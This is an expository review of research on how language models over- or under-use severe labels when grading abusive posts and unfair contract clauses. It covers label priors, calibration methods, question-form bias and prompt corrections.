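GPT-3.5 could still partly tell which posts were worse, but it did not adjust how often it used each label. Its F1 scores imply that 68% of its "hate speech" labels were correct on HateXplain and 27% on Davidson-2017, compared with 31% and 6% for random labelling. It found 29% of the hateful posts in HateXplain and about half of those in Davidson-2017.

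GPT-3.5 also favoured the label "offensive" on a third dataset, which makes it less likely that the two matching totals are a coincidence. In the second HASOC task, every post is abusive, and the model has to choose between hate speech, offensive and profane. GPT-3.5 labelled about 63% of these posts offensive, while the annotators gave that label to 25%.

LLaMA 2-Chat's result on the same task is more surprising because the model over-labelled abuse on all four yes-or-no tasks. It labelled only 5% of the HASOC posts "hate speech", compared with the annotators' 43%, and labelled most of the posts profane. A model can therefore over-label abuse in general while under-labelling the most severe category.

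Flan-T5 does not fit the training explanation here either. It had no preference training and under-labelled abuse on most of the yes-or-no tasks, but it over-used "hate speech" on both three-label datasets and applied it to half of HateXplain. The four models over-used that label in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

However, these labels are an imperfect severity scale. Hate speech attacks people as members of a group, so a vicious insult aimed at one person may count only as offensive. A model that confuses the two labels may have misjudged the target of the abuse rather than its severity.

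### Telling the model how common abuse is

If a model's prior over the labels causes part of the error, giving it the correct label frequencies should help. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence to the prompt that either gave each label's percentage in the training data or used words to rank the labels by frequency.

It helped most where the error was largest. On Civil-Comments, where annotators labelled 8% of the comments toxic, the share LLaMA 2-Chat labelled toxic fell from 49% to 31% with percentages and to 15% with words. On OLID, though, the version with words lowered the model's share from 36% to 13%, when the correct share was 28%. On HASOC, it changed a nearly correct total to one that was two-thirds too low.

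LLaMA 2-Chat's average bias with the wording version was −9%. This average combines a 94% excess on Civil-Comments with shortfalls of 67%, 55% and 9% on the other datasets, so it is a poor guide to the model's behaviour on any of them.

The other models responded differently. Giving the label frequencies as percentages increased GPT-3.5's average over-use of the abusive label from 21% to 34%, while giving them in words made it under-use the label by 37%. Flan-T5's labelling barely changed. It under-used the label by 28% when the prompt gave the true frequencies and by 26% when the prompt included the false claim that three-quarters of the posts were abusive.

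Use of the severe label was especially sensitive to the label frequencies given in the prompt. On Davidson-2017, GPT-3.5 labelled 11% of posts as hate speech when given no frequencies and 5% when given the true percentages. When told that the three labels were equally common, GPT-3.5 labelled 68% of posts as hate speech if this was expressed in numbers and 81% if it was expressed in words. LLaMA 2-Chat almost stopped using the label when given the true percentages.

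One sentence about frequency thus changed GPT-3.5's use of the severe label by more than the difference between any two of the four models under their basic prompts. This makes it hard to attribute a model's tendency under a single prompt to a lasting effect of its training.

Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 which labels it had used too much or too little. This reduced its average bias on the yes-or-no tasks from +21% to −5%. On HateXplain, it brought the number of "hate speech" labels within 7% of the annotators' total, but the model then labelled only 3% of posts normal, compared with 41% for the annotators. The user also needs some labelled posts to find out which way the model errs.

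### Three small models with different errors

A more recent audit by Kotte compared Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model labelled tweets for six tasks under four prompts. The table gives the error rates for the two harm tasks under the neutral prompt, which contained only the instructions and the permitted labels.

| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets called offensive | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets called hateful |
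|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Mistral and Qwen over-labelled hate speech, marking 75% and 71% of the tweets as hateful when the correct share was 43%. Zephyr's total was right only because its errors cancelled out. On offensive language, Zephyr was the model that under-labelled, missing nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets.

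Mistral's results on offensive language are harder to classify, because it missed 31% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 17% of the others, yet still labelled too many tweets offensive overall. The published scores imply that only about 28% of the 860 tweets were offensive, so the model made roughly 75 misses and 102 false alarms, and labelled 31% of the tweets offensive.

With the same two error rates, Mistral would underestimate the number of offensive tweets in any collection where they made up more than about 35% of the total. Whether a model "over-predicts" or "under-predicts" harm can therefore depend on the sample, even if its error rates stay the same.

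Zephyr's results are also evidence against the explanation that models simply avoid harsh words. It applied the label "offensive" much less readily than "hate speech", although "hate speech" is the more serious accusation.

Kotte's results also don't fit well with the explanation that preference training causes over-labelling. Kotte describes Zephyr as heavily preference-optimised, yet it under-labelled offensive language more than the other two models did. The explanation could still hold if Zephyr's preference data mostly rewarded helpfulness, because Zhang and colleagues attribute over-labelling to judgements about safety in particular. The cause would then be preference training on safety, not preference training in general.

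The three models differ in their pretrained base, their data and their later training, so Kotte does not claim to have isolated the effect of training. However, Zephyr's developers started from an early Mistral-7B model, so later training is a likely source of the difference between Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct. The comparison does not show which part of that training mattered.

One of the four prompts told the model that it was deeply committed to safety, fairness and avoiding harm, and that it was being evaluated for alignment with human values. With this prompt, the share of tweets labelled hateful fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for all three models, whereas it should have risen if a concern for safety makes models over-flag. The sample had only 500 tweets, so the drops may be noise, but there is no sign of a rise.

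No prompt corrected every model. Letting Zephyr reason briefly before answering reduced the share of hateful tweets it missed from 32% to 20%, apparently without adding false alarms, but the same prompt made Mistral and Qwen miss slightly more. Telling Zephyr that it was a deterministic classification function lowered the share of tweets it labelled hateful from 43% to 37%.

All three models understated opposition to abortion. In a set of 280 tweets, 67.5% were opposed, but Zephyr labelled 28% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 44%. The models fell short under every prompt, by 14 to 42 percentage points, and Kotte reports that they tended to label the missed tweets as taking no position.

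This is neutrality bias rather than leniency about harm, and ordinary inaccuracy may account for part of it. When one label covers two-thirds of the cases, a model's mistakes remove more cases from that label than they add. A model that classified 60% of the tweets in each class correctly and split its errors evenly between the other two classes would label 47% as opposed, close to the figure for Mistral and Qwen. Zephyr's 28% is too low to be explained this way.

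### Harmless comments that models flag

Many developers and researchers suspect that swear words and slurs cause false alarms. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* by asking GPT-4o whether comments that human annotators had judged harmless were toxic. Their main sample had 30,000 comments from news sites. GPT-4o flagged 49% of the harmless comments that contained an offensive term and 6% of those that did not.

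Offensive terms clearly matter, but 70% of the false alarms were harmless comments without them, because such comments were far more numerous. Telling the model to ignore swearing would leave most of the false alarms in place. A short comment without context can be enough to cause an error, as when GPT-3.5 judged "Yes you are." toxic.

On a second dataset, GPT-4o had a much higher false alarm rate of 73% for harmless comments with offensive terms. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the annotators had looked for hate speech while the prompt was about toxicity. An ordinary insult can be toxic without being hate speech, so GPT-4o's labels may have been correct.

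Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the comments from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). On the news-site sample, most of the harmless comments it over-labelled got a 3 (4,892 comments), and only 502 got a 4 or 5. A website that removed everything rated 3 or higher would delete 18% of the harmless comments, while one that removed only comments rated 4 or higher would delete fewer than 2%.

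Political context had a small effect. When a prefix attributed each comment to a Republican in a discussion about politics, GPT-3.5's false alarm rate was 2.1%, compared with 1.0% for a neutral prefix. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 0.8% and 0.6%. Across eleven models, larger versions generally over-flagged less than smaller ones.

Small models can over-flag even when the prompt instructs them to answer "no" if unsure. The prompt in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) included this instruction, a definition of the harm and examples. The table shows the share of posts that each of three models flagged when judging one post at a time.

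| Type of harm | Correct share | LLaMA-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38% | 71% | 46% | 70% |
| Offensive language | 33% | 69% | 47% | 59% |
| Toxic comments | 11% | 37% | 22% | 37% |

The Mistral and Qwen models are the same versions Kotte tested. In Kotte's audit, Mistral's total for offensive language was only about 3 percentage points too high, but here it was 26 points too high. The posts were not identical, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, a definition, examples and an instruction to hold back when unsure did not prevent heavy over-labelling.

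When the models had to pick out the harmful sentences from a long numbered list, the number they flagged was much closer to the correct total, but they often flagged the wrong sentences. As the researchers added harmless sentences to the list, the models found a smaller share of the harmful ones. A moderator who pastes in a whole discussion thread may therefore get more misses than tests on single posts suggest.

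### Harmful comments that models miss

In that experiment, models found explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm, which has no obvious insult or slur. The problem is clearer in *Beyond Binary Moderation* (Dev, Sultana and Bosu, 2025), a study of sexist and misogynistic comments on the code-sharing site GitHub. Models sorted 1,440 comments into eleven harmful categories and a neutral one. With the best prompt, GPT-4o labelled 103 of the 440 harmful comments neutral and flagged only 6 of the 1,000 neutral ones as harmful.

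Many of the missed comments were jokes or indirect put-downs. GPT-4o missed a "yo mama" joke about weight, explaining that the joke expressed concern about someone's health. It also treated as neutral dismissive comments that called a contributor "another high school girl" or referred to the film *Mean Girls*. In the category for discrediting someone's ability, it labelled 21 of 40 comments neutral.

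Some of these misses are debatable. The annotators labelled a pun about dyslexic people walking into "a bra" as sexist because it mentions women's clothing, but others might call it merely silly. The false alarms included a comment with the word "slave", which probably referred to the "master-slave" design in computing.

The same study hints that the name of a label matters. Under the first prompt, none of the models recognised any victim blaming. After Dev and colleagues renamed the category "Dismissing", GPT-4o correctly classified 34 of the 40 comments in that category. However, they also rewrote the definition and added examples, so the improvement can't be credited to the milder name alone. They revised the prompt through 20 versions while testing it on the same comments, so the final results are probably better than they would be on new ones.

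GPT-4o over-flagged harmless news comments in one study and missed nearly a quarter of the sexist comments in another. The tests used different prompts and definitions, and most of the neutral GitHub comments were technical remarks that would be hard to mistake for abuse. But both results make sense if the model relies on recognisable signs of hostility, because it would then flag friendly or neutral texts that contain those signs and miss hostile texts that don't.

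### Severity grades from newer models

Yes-or-no tests can't show how often a model uses the top of a severity scale. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 grade 1,250 prompts that people had written for a safety test. Annotators had rated each prompt as safe, low, medium or high in four categories of harm, and the models received definitions and examples of these levels. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

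| Category | "High" labels: annotators | "High" labels: GPT-5 | "High" labels: DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 96 | 107 | 130 |
| Sexual content | 108 | 93 | 59 |
| Violence | 106 | 123 | 116 |
| Self-harm | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| All | 344 | 359 | 341 |

Overall, both models used the top label about as often as the annotators did. GPT-5 used it slightly more often, and gave it to 82% of the cases that the annotators had given it to. DeepSeek's total almost matched the annotators', but it gave the label to only 66% of those cases. It over-used the label for hate and gave it to about half as many sexual prompts as the annotators did. An average over the four categories would have hidden both errors.

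The models did worse on chatbot replies to the same prompts, and few of these replies were harmful. GPT-5 made 233 false alarms and missed 76 harmful ratings. Yet neither model gave a "high" rating to any of the seven replies that the annotators rated "high". As with LLaMA 2-Chat on the HASOC posts, over-labelling at the bottom of the scale accompanied under-labelling at the top.

Hu and colleagues had other language models sort GPT-5's errors by likely cause. They attributed 143 of the false alarms to harmful-sounding words in safe replies, such as refusals or offers of crisis support. They linked 63 of the 76 misses to educational, medical, fictional or similar framing in the replies, which apparently led GPT-5 to treat harmful detail as safe.

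The human ratings again leave room for disagreement. The annotators gave one of the seven "high" ratings to a reply with safety advice about bondage equipment, because it contained detailed sexual instructions. They also rated a historical explanation of the thumbscrew as medium violence. A grader who considers a text's purpose could reasonably choose a milder label, and the scoring would count that as under-labelling.

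Results for models released in 2026 don't support a general claim of under-labelling either. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, all nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human annotator.

The claim that language models are generally too mild is therefore wrong. The broad version of the training explanation is also wrong, since Flan-T5 over-used "hate speech" without preference training and Zephyr under-labelled offensive language with it. Some models may still give too few texts the most severe label even when they flag harm readily. To test this, researchers need graded labels and separate results for the most severe category. They also need to vary how common severe cases are, because GPT-3.5 assigned labels in nearly constant proportions, which looked too harsh on one dataset and too mild on another.

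## When uncertainty makes the middle label the likely answer

A rater who is willing to give severe labels can still give too few of them. When the rater is unsure how bad a text is, the middle label is often closest to the truth on average. Where severe cases are rare, most texts that look severe may not be. The wording and layout of the prompt also make language models favour some labels, which can push their answers towards either end of the scale.

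### The middle label as the best bet

Suppose a rater reads a contract clause and thinks there is a 30% chance it is clearly fair (level 0), a 25% chance it is potentially unfair (level 1) and a 45% chance it is clearly unfair (level 2). The best label depends on how the rater weighs errors. In the last column of the table, each level of under-labelling counts three times as much as a level of over-labelling.

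| Label chosen | Chance of being right | Expected distance from the truth | Expected cost, under-labelling tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly fair | 30% | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| Potentially unfair | 25% | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| Clearly unfair | 45% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

"Clearly unfair" is the most probable label, but its expected distance from the correct label is 0.25 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.85, compared with 0.30 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.75 for "potentially unfair". A rater who wants to minimize the average distance therefore chooses "potentially unfair", even though it is the label least likely to be correct.

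Tripling the penalty for under-labelling raises the expected penalty for "potentially unfair" to 0.30 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 1.65, while "clearly unfair" stays at 0.85 because the top label can never be too mild. "Clearly unfair" becomes the better choice once the penalty for under-labelling is more than about 1.2 times the penalty for over-labelling.

Ioannou and colleagues penalized errors on the terms-of-service clauses by half the distance between labels, so a rater trying to score well would pick the middle label here. A consumer who might drop a valid claim because of a mild label has reason to prefer the tripled penalty.

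If the chances were reversed, with 45% for "clearly fair" and 30% for "clearly unfair", the middle label would again have the smallest expected distance. An unsure rater who minimises distance therefore overrates mild texts and underrates severe ones, a pattern called central tendency.

### When severe cases are rare

In the commercial contracts that Singhal and colleagues tested, 26 of 360 sentences were clearly unfair. Knowing only this, a rater should put the odds against a sentence being clearly unfair at 334 to 26, or about 13 to 1. By Bayes' rule, "clearly unfair" becomes more likely than not only when the sentence's features are more than about 13 times as common among clearly unfair sentences as among the rest.

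Even strong evidence that a sentence is clearly unfair can leave that label less likely than not. Suppose the phrase "at its sole discretion" appeared in 60% of the clearly unfair sentences and 10% of the others. It would then occur in about 16 clearly unfair sentences and 33 others, so a sentence containing it would have only a 32% chance of being clearly unfair. A rater with no other clue, choosing between "clearly unfair" and "not clearly unfair", would be right most often by never using the severe label. Recall for that label would be zero, even if the rater had no reluctance to use it. With three labels, the severe label could be the best choice at a probability somewhat below 50%, because it would only need to be more likely than each of the other two.

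The same calculation fits part of Gemini 1.5 Flash's behaviour on the terms-of-service clauses. Of the 1,200 judgements, 209 concerned clearly unfair clauses, so the odds against a clause being clearly unfair were 4.7 to 1. When the firmest prompt got Gemini to use the severe label, the model gave it to 20% of the clearly unfair clauses and 13% of the others. The label was therefore only 1.6 times as common on clearly unfair clauses, far below the 4.7 times needed to outweigh the odds. A rater with evidence this weak who aimed only to be right as often as possible would almost never answer "clearly unfair". Gemini also rarely gave that answer under the basic prompt.

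The comparison is rough, because 1.6 is an average and the evidence may have been stronger for some clauses. However, Gemini labeled nine clauses severe under the basic prompt, and the annotators had labeled none of them severe.

Gemini also called 472 clauses clearly fair, while the annotators called 130 fair, and rarity doesn't explain this half of its error. A rater who knew the true proportions would have labeled doubtful clauses "potentially unfair", the right answer for 72% of the clauses. But the prompt did not give the proportions, and Gemini's labels may have reflected a more ordinary mix. In the contracts that Juttu and colleagues used, 11% of the clauses were unfair, whereas 89% of those in the Gemini test were at least potentially unfair. A bias toward something like the first figure would make a model too lenient at both boundaries of the scale, as Gemini was, but nobody has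 tested whether Gemini had this bias.

### What a language model computes

These calculations describe an ideal rater, and a language model does not carry them out when it answers. Developers pretrain the model to reduce cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that a sufficiently flexible model minimises this penalty by matching the true probabilities. The penalty does not depend on the distance between labels, so if the correct token is "severe", it is the same whether the model put the rest of its probability on "moderate" or on "harmless".

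The distance between labels usually doesn't affect the answer either. Greedy decoding, the common procedure, takes the most probable token at each step. With the probabilities in the first example, it would give "clearly unfair", so the argument for the middle label would not apply.

In an example from Lukasik and colleagues, a model reading a product review gives one star a probability of 30%, three stars 30% and five stars 40%. Greedy decoding picks five stars, the most likely rating, but the median, three stars, has the smallest expected distance from the true rating. The researchers sampled 16 answers for each Amazon review and took the median. This cut the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest, partly because larger models sometimes spread their probability over fewer ratings.

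The argument from rarity does apply to greedy decoding, which can remove a minority label entirely even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model correctly puts 60% on "potentially unfair", 30% on "clearly unfair" and 10% on "clearly fair" for each of 100 similar clauses. Greedy decoding labels all 100 "potentially unfair", although 30 are clearly unfair. If the model instead drew each label at random using those probabilities, it would use "clearly unfair" about 30 times, though often on the wrong clauses.

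Later training can make the distance between labels matter again. *REAL* (2026) trains models to grade other models' answers, using a penalty based on the squared distance between the model's score and the correct one. It proves that the ideal score under this penalty is the expected value. For the clause in the first example, the expected value is 1.15, which rounds to "potentially unfair". A grader trained this way is therefore trained to move towards the middle label when it is uncertain. For a general-purpose chatbot, the distance calculation at most describes how the model behaves, and researchers have to test whether it does.

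### Preferences that exist before the text is read

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three sources of label priors in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the worked examples in the prompt, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining data. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

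A strong prior toward one label can make a model misclassify many texts even when it distinguishes the classes well. With one prompt for judging whether reviews were positive or negative, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual 50% cut-off produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 68% made it 94% accurate.

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration to measure and remove this lean. The user replaces the text with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. After one negative and one positive worked example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% likely to be positive, where an unbiased model would have said 50%. The correction is:

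q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p is the list of label probabilities for the real text, and p_cf is the list for the empty text. Multiplying by W divides each probability in p by the matching one in p_cf. Softmax turns these ratios into probabilities that add up to 1 without changing their order, so the chosen label is the one with the largest ratio.

In an invented example, a model gives a clause a 30% probability of being "clearly fair", 50% "potentially unfair" and 20% "clearly unfair". When "N/A" replaces the clause, the probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. Dividing the first set by the second gives 1.0, 0.83 and 2.0, so the corrected label is "clearly unfair", although it had the lowest original probability. The clause doubled the probability of that label, but the model's prior for "potentially unfair" was high enough to keep it the most likely label before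 correction.

The method assumes that every label should be equally likely for an empty text, which is doubtful for grading harm. An empty clause takes nothing from the consumer, so "clearly fair" is a sensible answer rather than a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports a related failure in tasks that ask whether one text follows from another (entailment). When "N/A" stands in for both texts, a model may treat them as matching and lean towards "entailment".

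The choice of label words can affect a model's answers more than the texts it is classifying. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each prompt had eight worked examples, four for each label. The table shows how often each model used the harmless label for two pairs of safety words, when the correct share was 50%.

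| Model | Texts labelled "safe" (not "unsafe") | Texts labelled "clean" (not "toxic") |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 35% | 100% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 30% | 100% |
| iLLaDA | 0% | 43% |
| Llama-3 | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 46% |

All five models favoured the harsh label "unsafe", two of them every time, while both versions of LLaDA gave every text the mild label "clean". The first three models in the table are diffusion models, which fill in missing words over several steps. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 write from left to right, as most language models do. When the labels were "circle" and "square", every model answered "circle" every time, which a reluctance to be harsh can't explain.

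Word frequency in ordinary text predicted these preferences poorly. Where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the more common word was preferred in only 7 of 14 cases. This weakens any claim that models avoid "severe" or "toxic" merely because such words are rare on the web.

Models also have priors over numbered labels. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models on pairs of sentences, with "0" for neutral, "1" for entailment and "2" for contradiction. The three answers were equally common in the data, but the models strongly favoured "1", and Llama 3.1 8B never answered "2". Because "1" always meant entailment, we can't tell from this experiment whether the models favoured the digit or its meaning.

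The terms-of-service prompt used the same three digits, with "1" for "potentially unfair". A preference for "1" could therefore have produced some of Gemini's middle labels, although its many 0s under the basic prompt show that something else also affected its choices. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can favour a label because of its length. When a model writes the label out, this bias could also affect its choice between "fair" and "potentially unfair".

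None of these preferences is a stable trait of a model. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated a correction in one set-up and applied it in another that differed only in the model, the prompt or the dataset. The correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in 10% of transfers between models or prompts and in 22% of transfers between datasets.

### The same legal question in different forms

The form of a question can change whether a model judges a contract clause void. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same legal questions in several forms. One set of questions covered 755 clauses from German consumer contracts. The table shows the share of these clauses that each model judged void, calculated from the published counts.

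| Model | "Valid" or "void"? | Is this clause valid? | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 95% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 22% | 69% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45% | 51% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 63% | 69% |

Mistral looks lenient when choosing between "valid" and "void" and severe when answering yes or no. GPT-4o shifts in the opposite direction. Conclusions about which model under-labels could therefore depend on which question format was tested.

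In English tasks, which included spotting hearsay and classifying clauses, Braun found that turning a choice between two named options into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o's share of such answers rose from 37% to 63%. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means in the question. The pattern was consistent only in English.

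The published counts support a different reading. In the question "Do you disagree that ...?", "no" means accepting the statement, so its count should be compared with acceptances in the original form, but Braun compares it with rejections. All five models answered "no" less often than they accepted the statement in the original form. GPT-4o accepted 2,129 statements when it had two named options and only 1,476 when asked whether it disagreed. In English, then, the models rejected the statement more often in every yes/no form, whether rejecting it meant answering "yes" or "no".

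In harm grading, a model that tends to reject statements will look harsh when asked whether a clause is fair and lenient when asked whether it is unfair. Braun used only one wording for each form, though, so other phrasings might give different results.

### The preference for "no" in moral dilemmas

The best-known evidence of a preference for "no" comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They found that chat models tend to answer "no" to questions about moral dilemmas, so rewording a question can reverse the advice. People showed no such bias, and the models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

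*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments. In the first, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Another used disputes adapted from "Am I the Asshole". The last compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version had neither. This suggests the biases come from later training, at least in Llama and for this kind of question.

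Later training does not always have this effect. On factual yes/no questions, Bhatt and Ivanova found that tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly than their pretrained versions. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, tuning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's bias from 0.41 to 0.13, where 0 means the model gives both answers equally often.

A model's "no" can come from a bias toward the word itself, toward its position among the answers, or toward rejecting what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the three using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models. The experiment switched between "approve" and "oppose", changed the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, collecting 1.35 million answers in total.

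Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off, had the largest pull towards "no", at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21. The model's preference for accepting or rejecting the proposal was indistinguishable from zero, so the pull was towards the word rather than a negative judgement.

GPT-5.6-Luna had the reverse problem when its reasoning was turned off. It showed almost no overall preference between "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42. If that carried over to contracts, the model would be more likely to call a clause unfair when asked whether it is unfair than when asked whether it is fair.

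Huang also shows how uncertainty and these preferences work together. The probability of choosing a course of action follows a curve:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. θ is the model's leaning on the dilemma, which Huang measured separately with graded ratings. m is how strongly the question's form influences the answer, and s sets how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. The plus sign applies when the form favours the action and the minus sign when it favours the alternative.

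If m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the two forms give 73% and 27% for a dilemma on which the model is evenly split (θ = 0), and 99% and 95% for one on which it leans strongly (θ = 0.8). The same preference therefore changes the answer when the model is unsure but hardly matters when it leans strongly. The measured answers followed this pattern, differing widely between the two forms on close dilemmas and only slightly on settled ones.

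### Uncertain answers are not always mild

Ioannou and colleagues argue that models choose vague or safe answers when a case is unclear, citing *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). That survey gave 28 models 687 clear moral scenarios, such as a driver deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as the user's terminally ill mother asking for help to die.

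Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and split their answers in the ambiguous ones. But every scenario offered only two actions, so the survey could not show that uncertainty leads to a moderate answer. The researchers also counted refusal as uncertainty, recording a probability of 50% for each action when a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a particular format.

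Several of the most capable models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences in most of the ambiguous scenarios. They typically chose one action about 80% of the time and largely agreed with one another. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences led to these clear preferences. If so, that training made the models more decisive in doubtful cases.

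The survey also distinguishes between a model that is unsure however the question is worded and one that answers firmly each time but changes its answer with the wording. Three small OpenAI models looked unsure about the clear scenarios mainly because their answers changed with the order and format of the options.

Ioannou and colleagues report their own evidence from XNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Gemini 1.5 Flash labeled 73% of the English pairs correctly. After a program replaced about 15% of the words with others that suited the context, Gemini answered "neutral" for most pairs in nearly every language. The researchers interpret this as a shift to a less committal answer.

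However, "neutral" may often have been correct. Suppose the first sentence says that a man is playing the guitar and the second that he is making music. If the program changes "music" to "dinner", the second sentence no longer follows from the first, yet "entailment" is still scored as correct. People would have to relabel the altered pairs to find out whether Gemini was hedging. Thai was the exception to the pattern, with answers spread more evenly over the three labels. Gemini's answers also varied most from run to run in Thai, so it did not default to "neutral" in the language where it showed the clearest sign of uncertainty.

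On the original pairs, the much smaller LLaMA 3.2-3B had a different default. It answered "entailment" to almost everything in Thai and was right 34% of the time, about the same as guessing. Ioannou and colleagues suggest that "entailment" was the model's safe option. But "entailment" is a definite claim, and if both it and "neutral" count as safe, a safe default can explain any result. A label prior is a simpler explanation, since the open models that Bhatt and Ivanova tested on English sentence pairs also favoured entailment.

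LLaMA's answers were also most consistent in Thai, where the gap between its most frequent and second most frequent answers over 30 runs was larger than in any other language tested. A model can thus repeat an answer consistently even when it has almost no information about the question, so neither the consistency of an answer nor its mildness reliably indicates what produced it.

### Telling uncertainty from reluctance

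Uncertainty, a label prior and a tendency to avoid accusations can each leave the severe column of a confusion matrix nearly empty, but they should produce different patterns in the rest of the matrix.

| Observation | If the model is uncertain | If it has a prior against the severe label | If it is reluctant to accuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious severe cases | It uses the severe label | It uses the severe label unless the prior is very strong | It still avoids the label |
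| Probability of "severe", compared across texts | Severe and moderate texts overlap | Severe texts rank higher, but too few pass the cut-off | Severe texts rank higher, but too few pass the cut-off |
| Neutral codes replace the label names | Little changes | Use of the top label may rise or fall | Use of the top label rises |

The results from ChatGPT Health fit the first column better than the third, because the tool recognised obvious emergencies such as strokes.

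Guo and Yuan come closest to a direct test of the second row, though only with two labels. In 45 combinations of model and label words, a model gave nearly all texts the same label. They took the difference between the two labels' scores for each text and subtracted the average difference over all texts. This restored an even split in all 45 cases and good accuracy in 36. In those 36, the model had already distinguished the texts, but the cut-off was wrong. In the other nine, it had no useful information about them. Contextual calibration, which uses an empty text instead of the average, fixed only 16.

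Gemini's answers to the terms-of-service clauses may reflect either reluctance or uncertainty. Its severe labels rose twelvefold after one line of encouragement, which may mean it had been reluctant to use them. But "do not hesitate" can also imply that over-labelling is a minor error, and an unsure rater who is told that will use the top label more often, and often wrongly.

Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by replacing the label names with neutral codes and recording the probability Gemini gives each label for every clause. They could then rank the clauses by the probability of the "clearly unfair" label. If the clearly unfair clauses ranked no higher than the rest under either set of names, the model would be uncertain or applying a different standard. If they ranked higher under both but passed the cut-off only with the codes, the accusatory wording would be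 the likely cause.

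## Corrections that restore the severe label, and what they cost

The right correction depends on why the severe label is missing. If the model misreads the scale, its user can define the labels more clearly. If it ranks the worst texts highest but rarely labels them severe, lowering the cut-off for that label will restore it. If it can't distinguish severe texts from moderate ones, lowering the cut-off mostly adds false alarms, and the user needs a better-trained model or human reviewers.

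### Changing the prompt

Rewording the prompt is the correction that takes the least work, because it needs few or no labelled examples. The table shows the results of four such changes in the experiments on contracts, clock drawings and abusive posts.

| Change | Model and task | Gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger instructions | Gemini 1.5 Flash, terms of service | Correct uses of "clearly unfair" rose from 0 to 42, out of 209 | Wrong uses rose from 9 to 127 |
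| Scored examples | GPT-5, clock drawings | Accuracy on the best drawings rose from 22% to 52% | Accuracy on the worst rose only from 35% to 41% |
| Stated label frequencies | GPT-3.5, abusive posts | "Hate speech" labels on one dataset fell from 11% to 5% (annotators: 6%) | On yes-or-no tasks, average over-use of the abusive label rose from 21% to 34% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Vicuna, commercial contracts | Recall for "clearly unfair" rose from 43% to 57% | In Kotte's audit, brief reasoning made two of three models miss slightly more hateful tweets |

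The scored drawings helped most where the prompt's definitions of two neighbouring scores were barely different, which is a reason to improve the definitions before trying anything that takes more resources.

### Defining each level

A useful definition states the rule that separates two neighbouring labels and gives an example of each. For termination clauses, the CLAUDETTE rules distinguish ending a contract for stated reasons from ending it at will.

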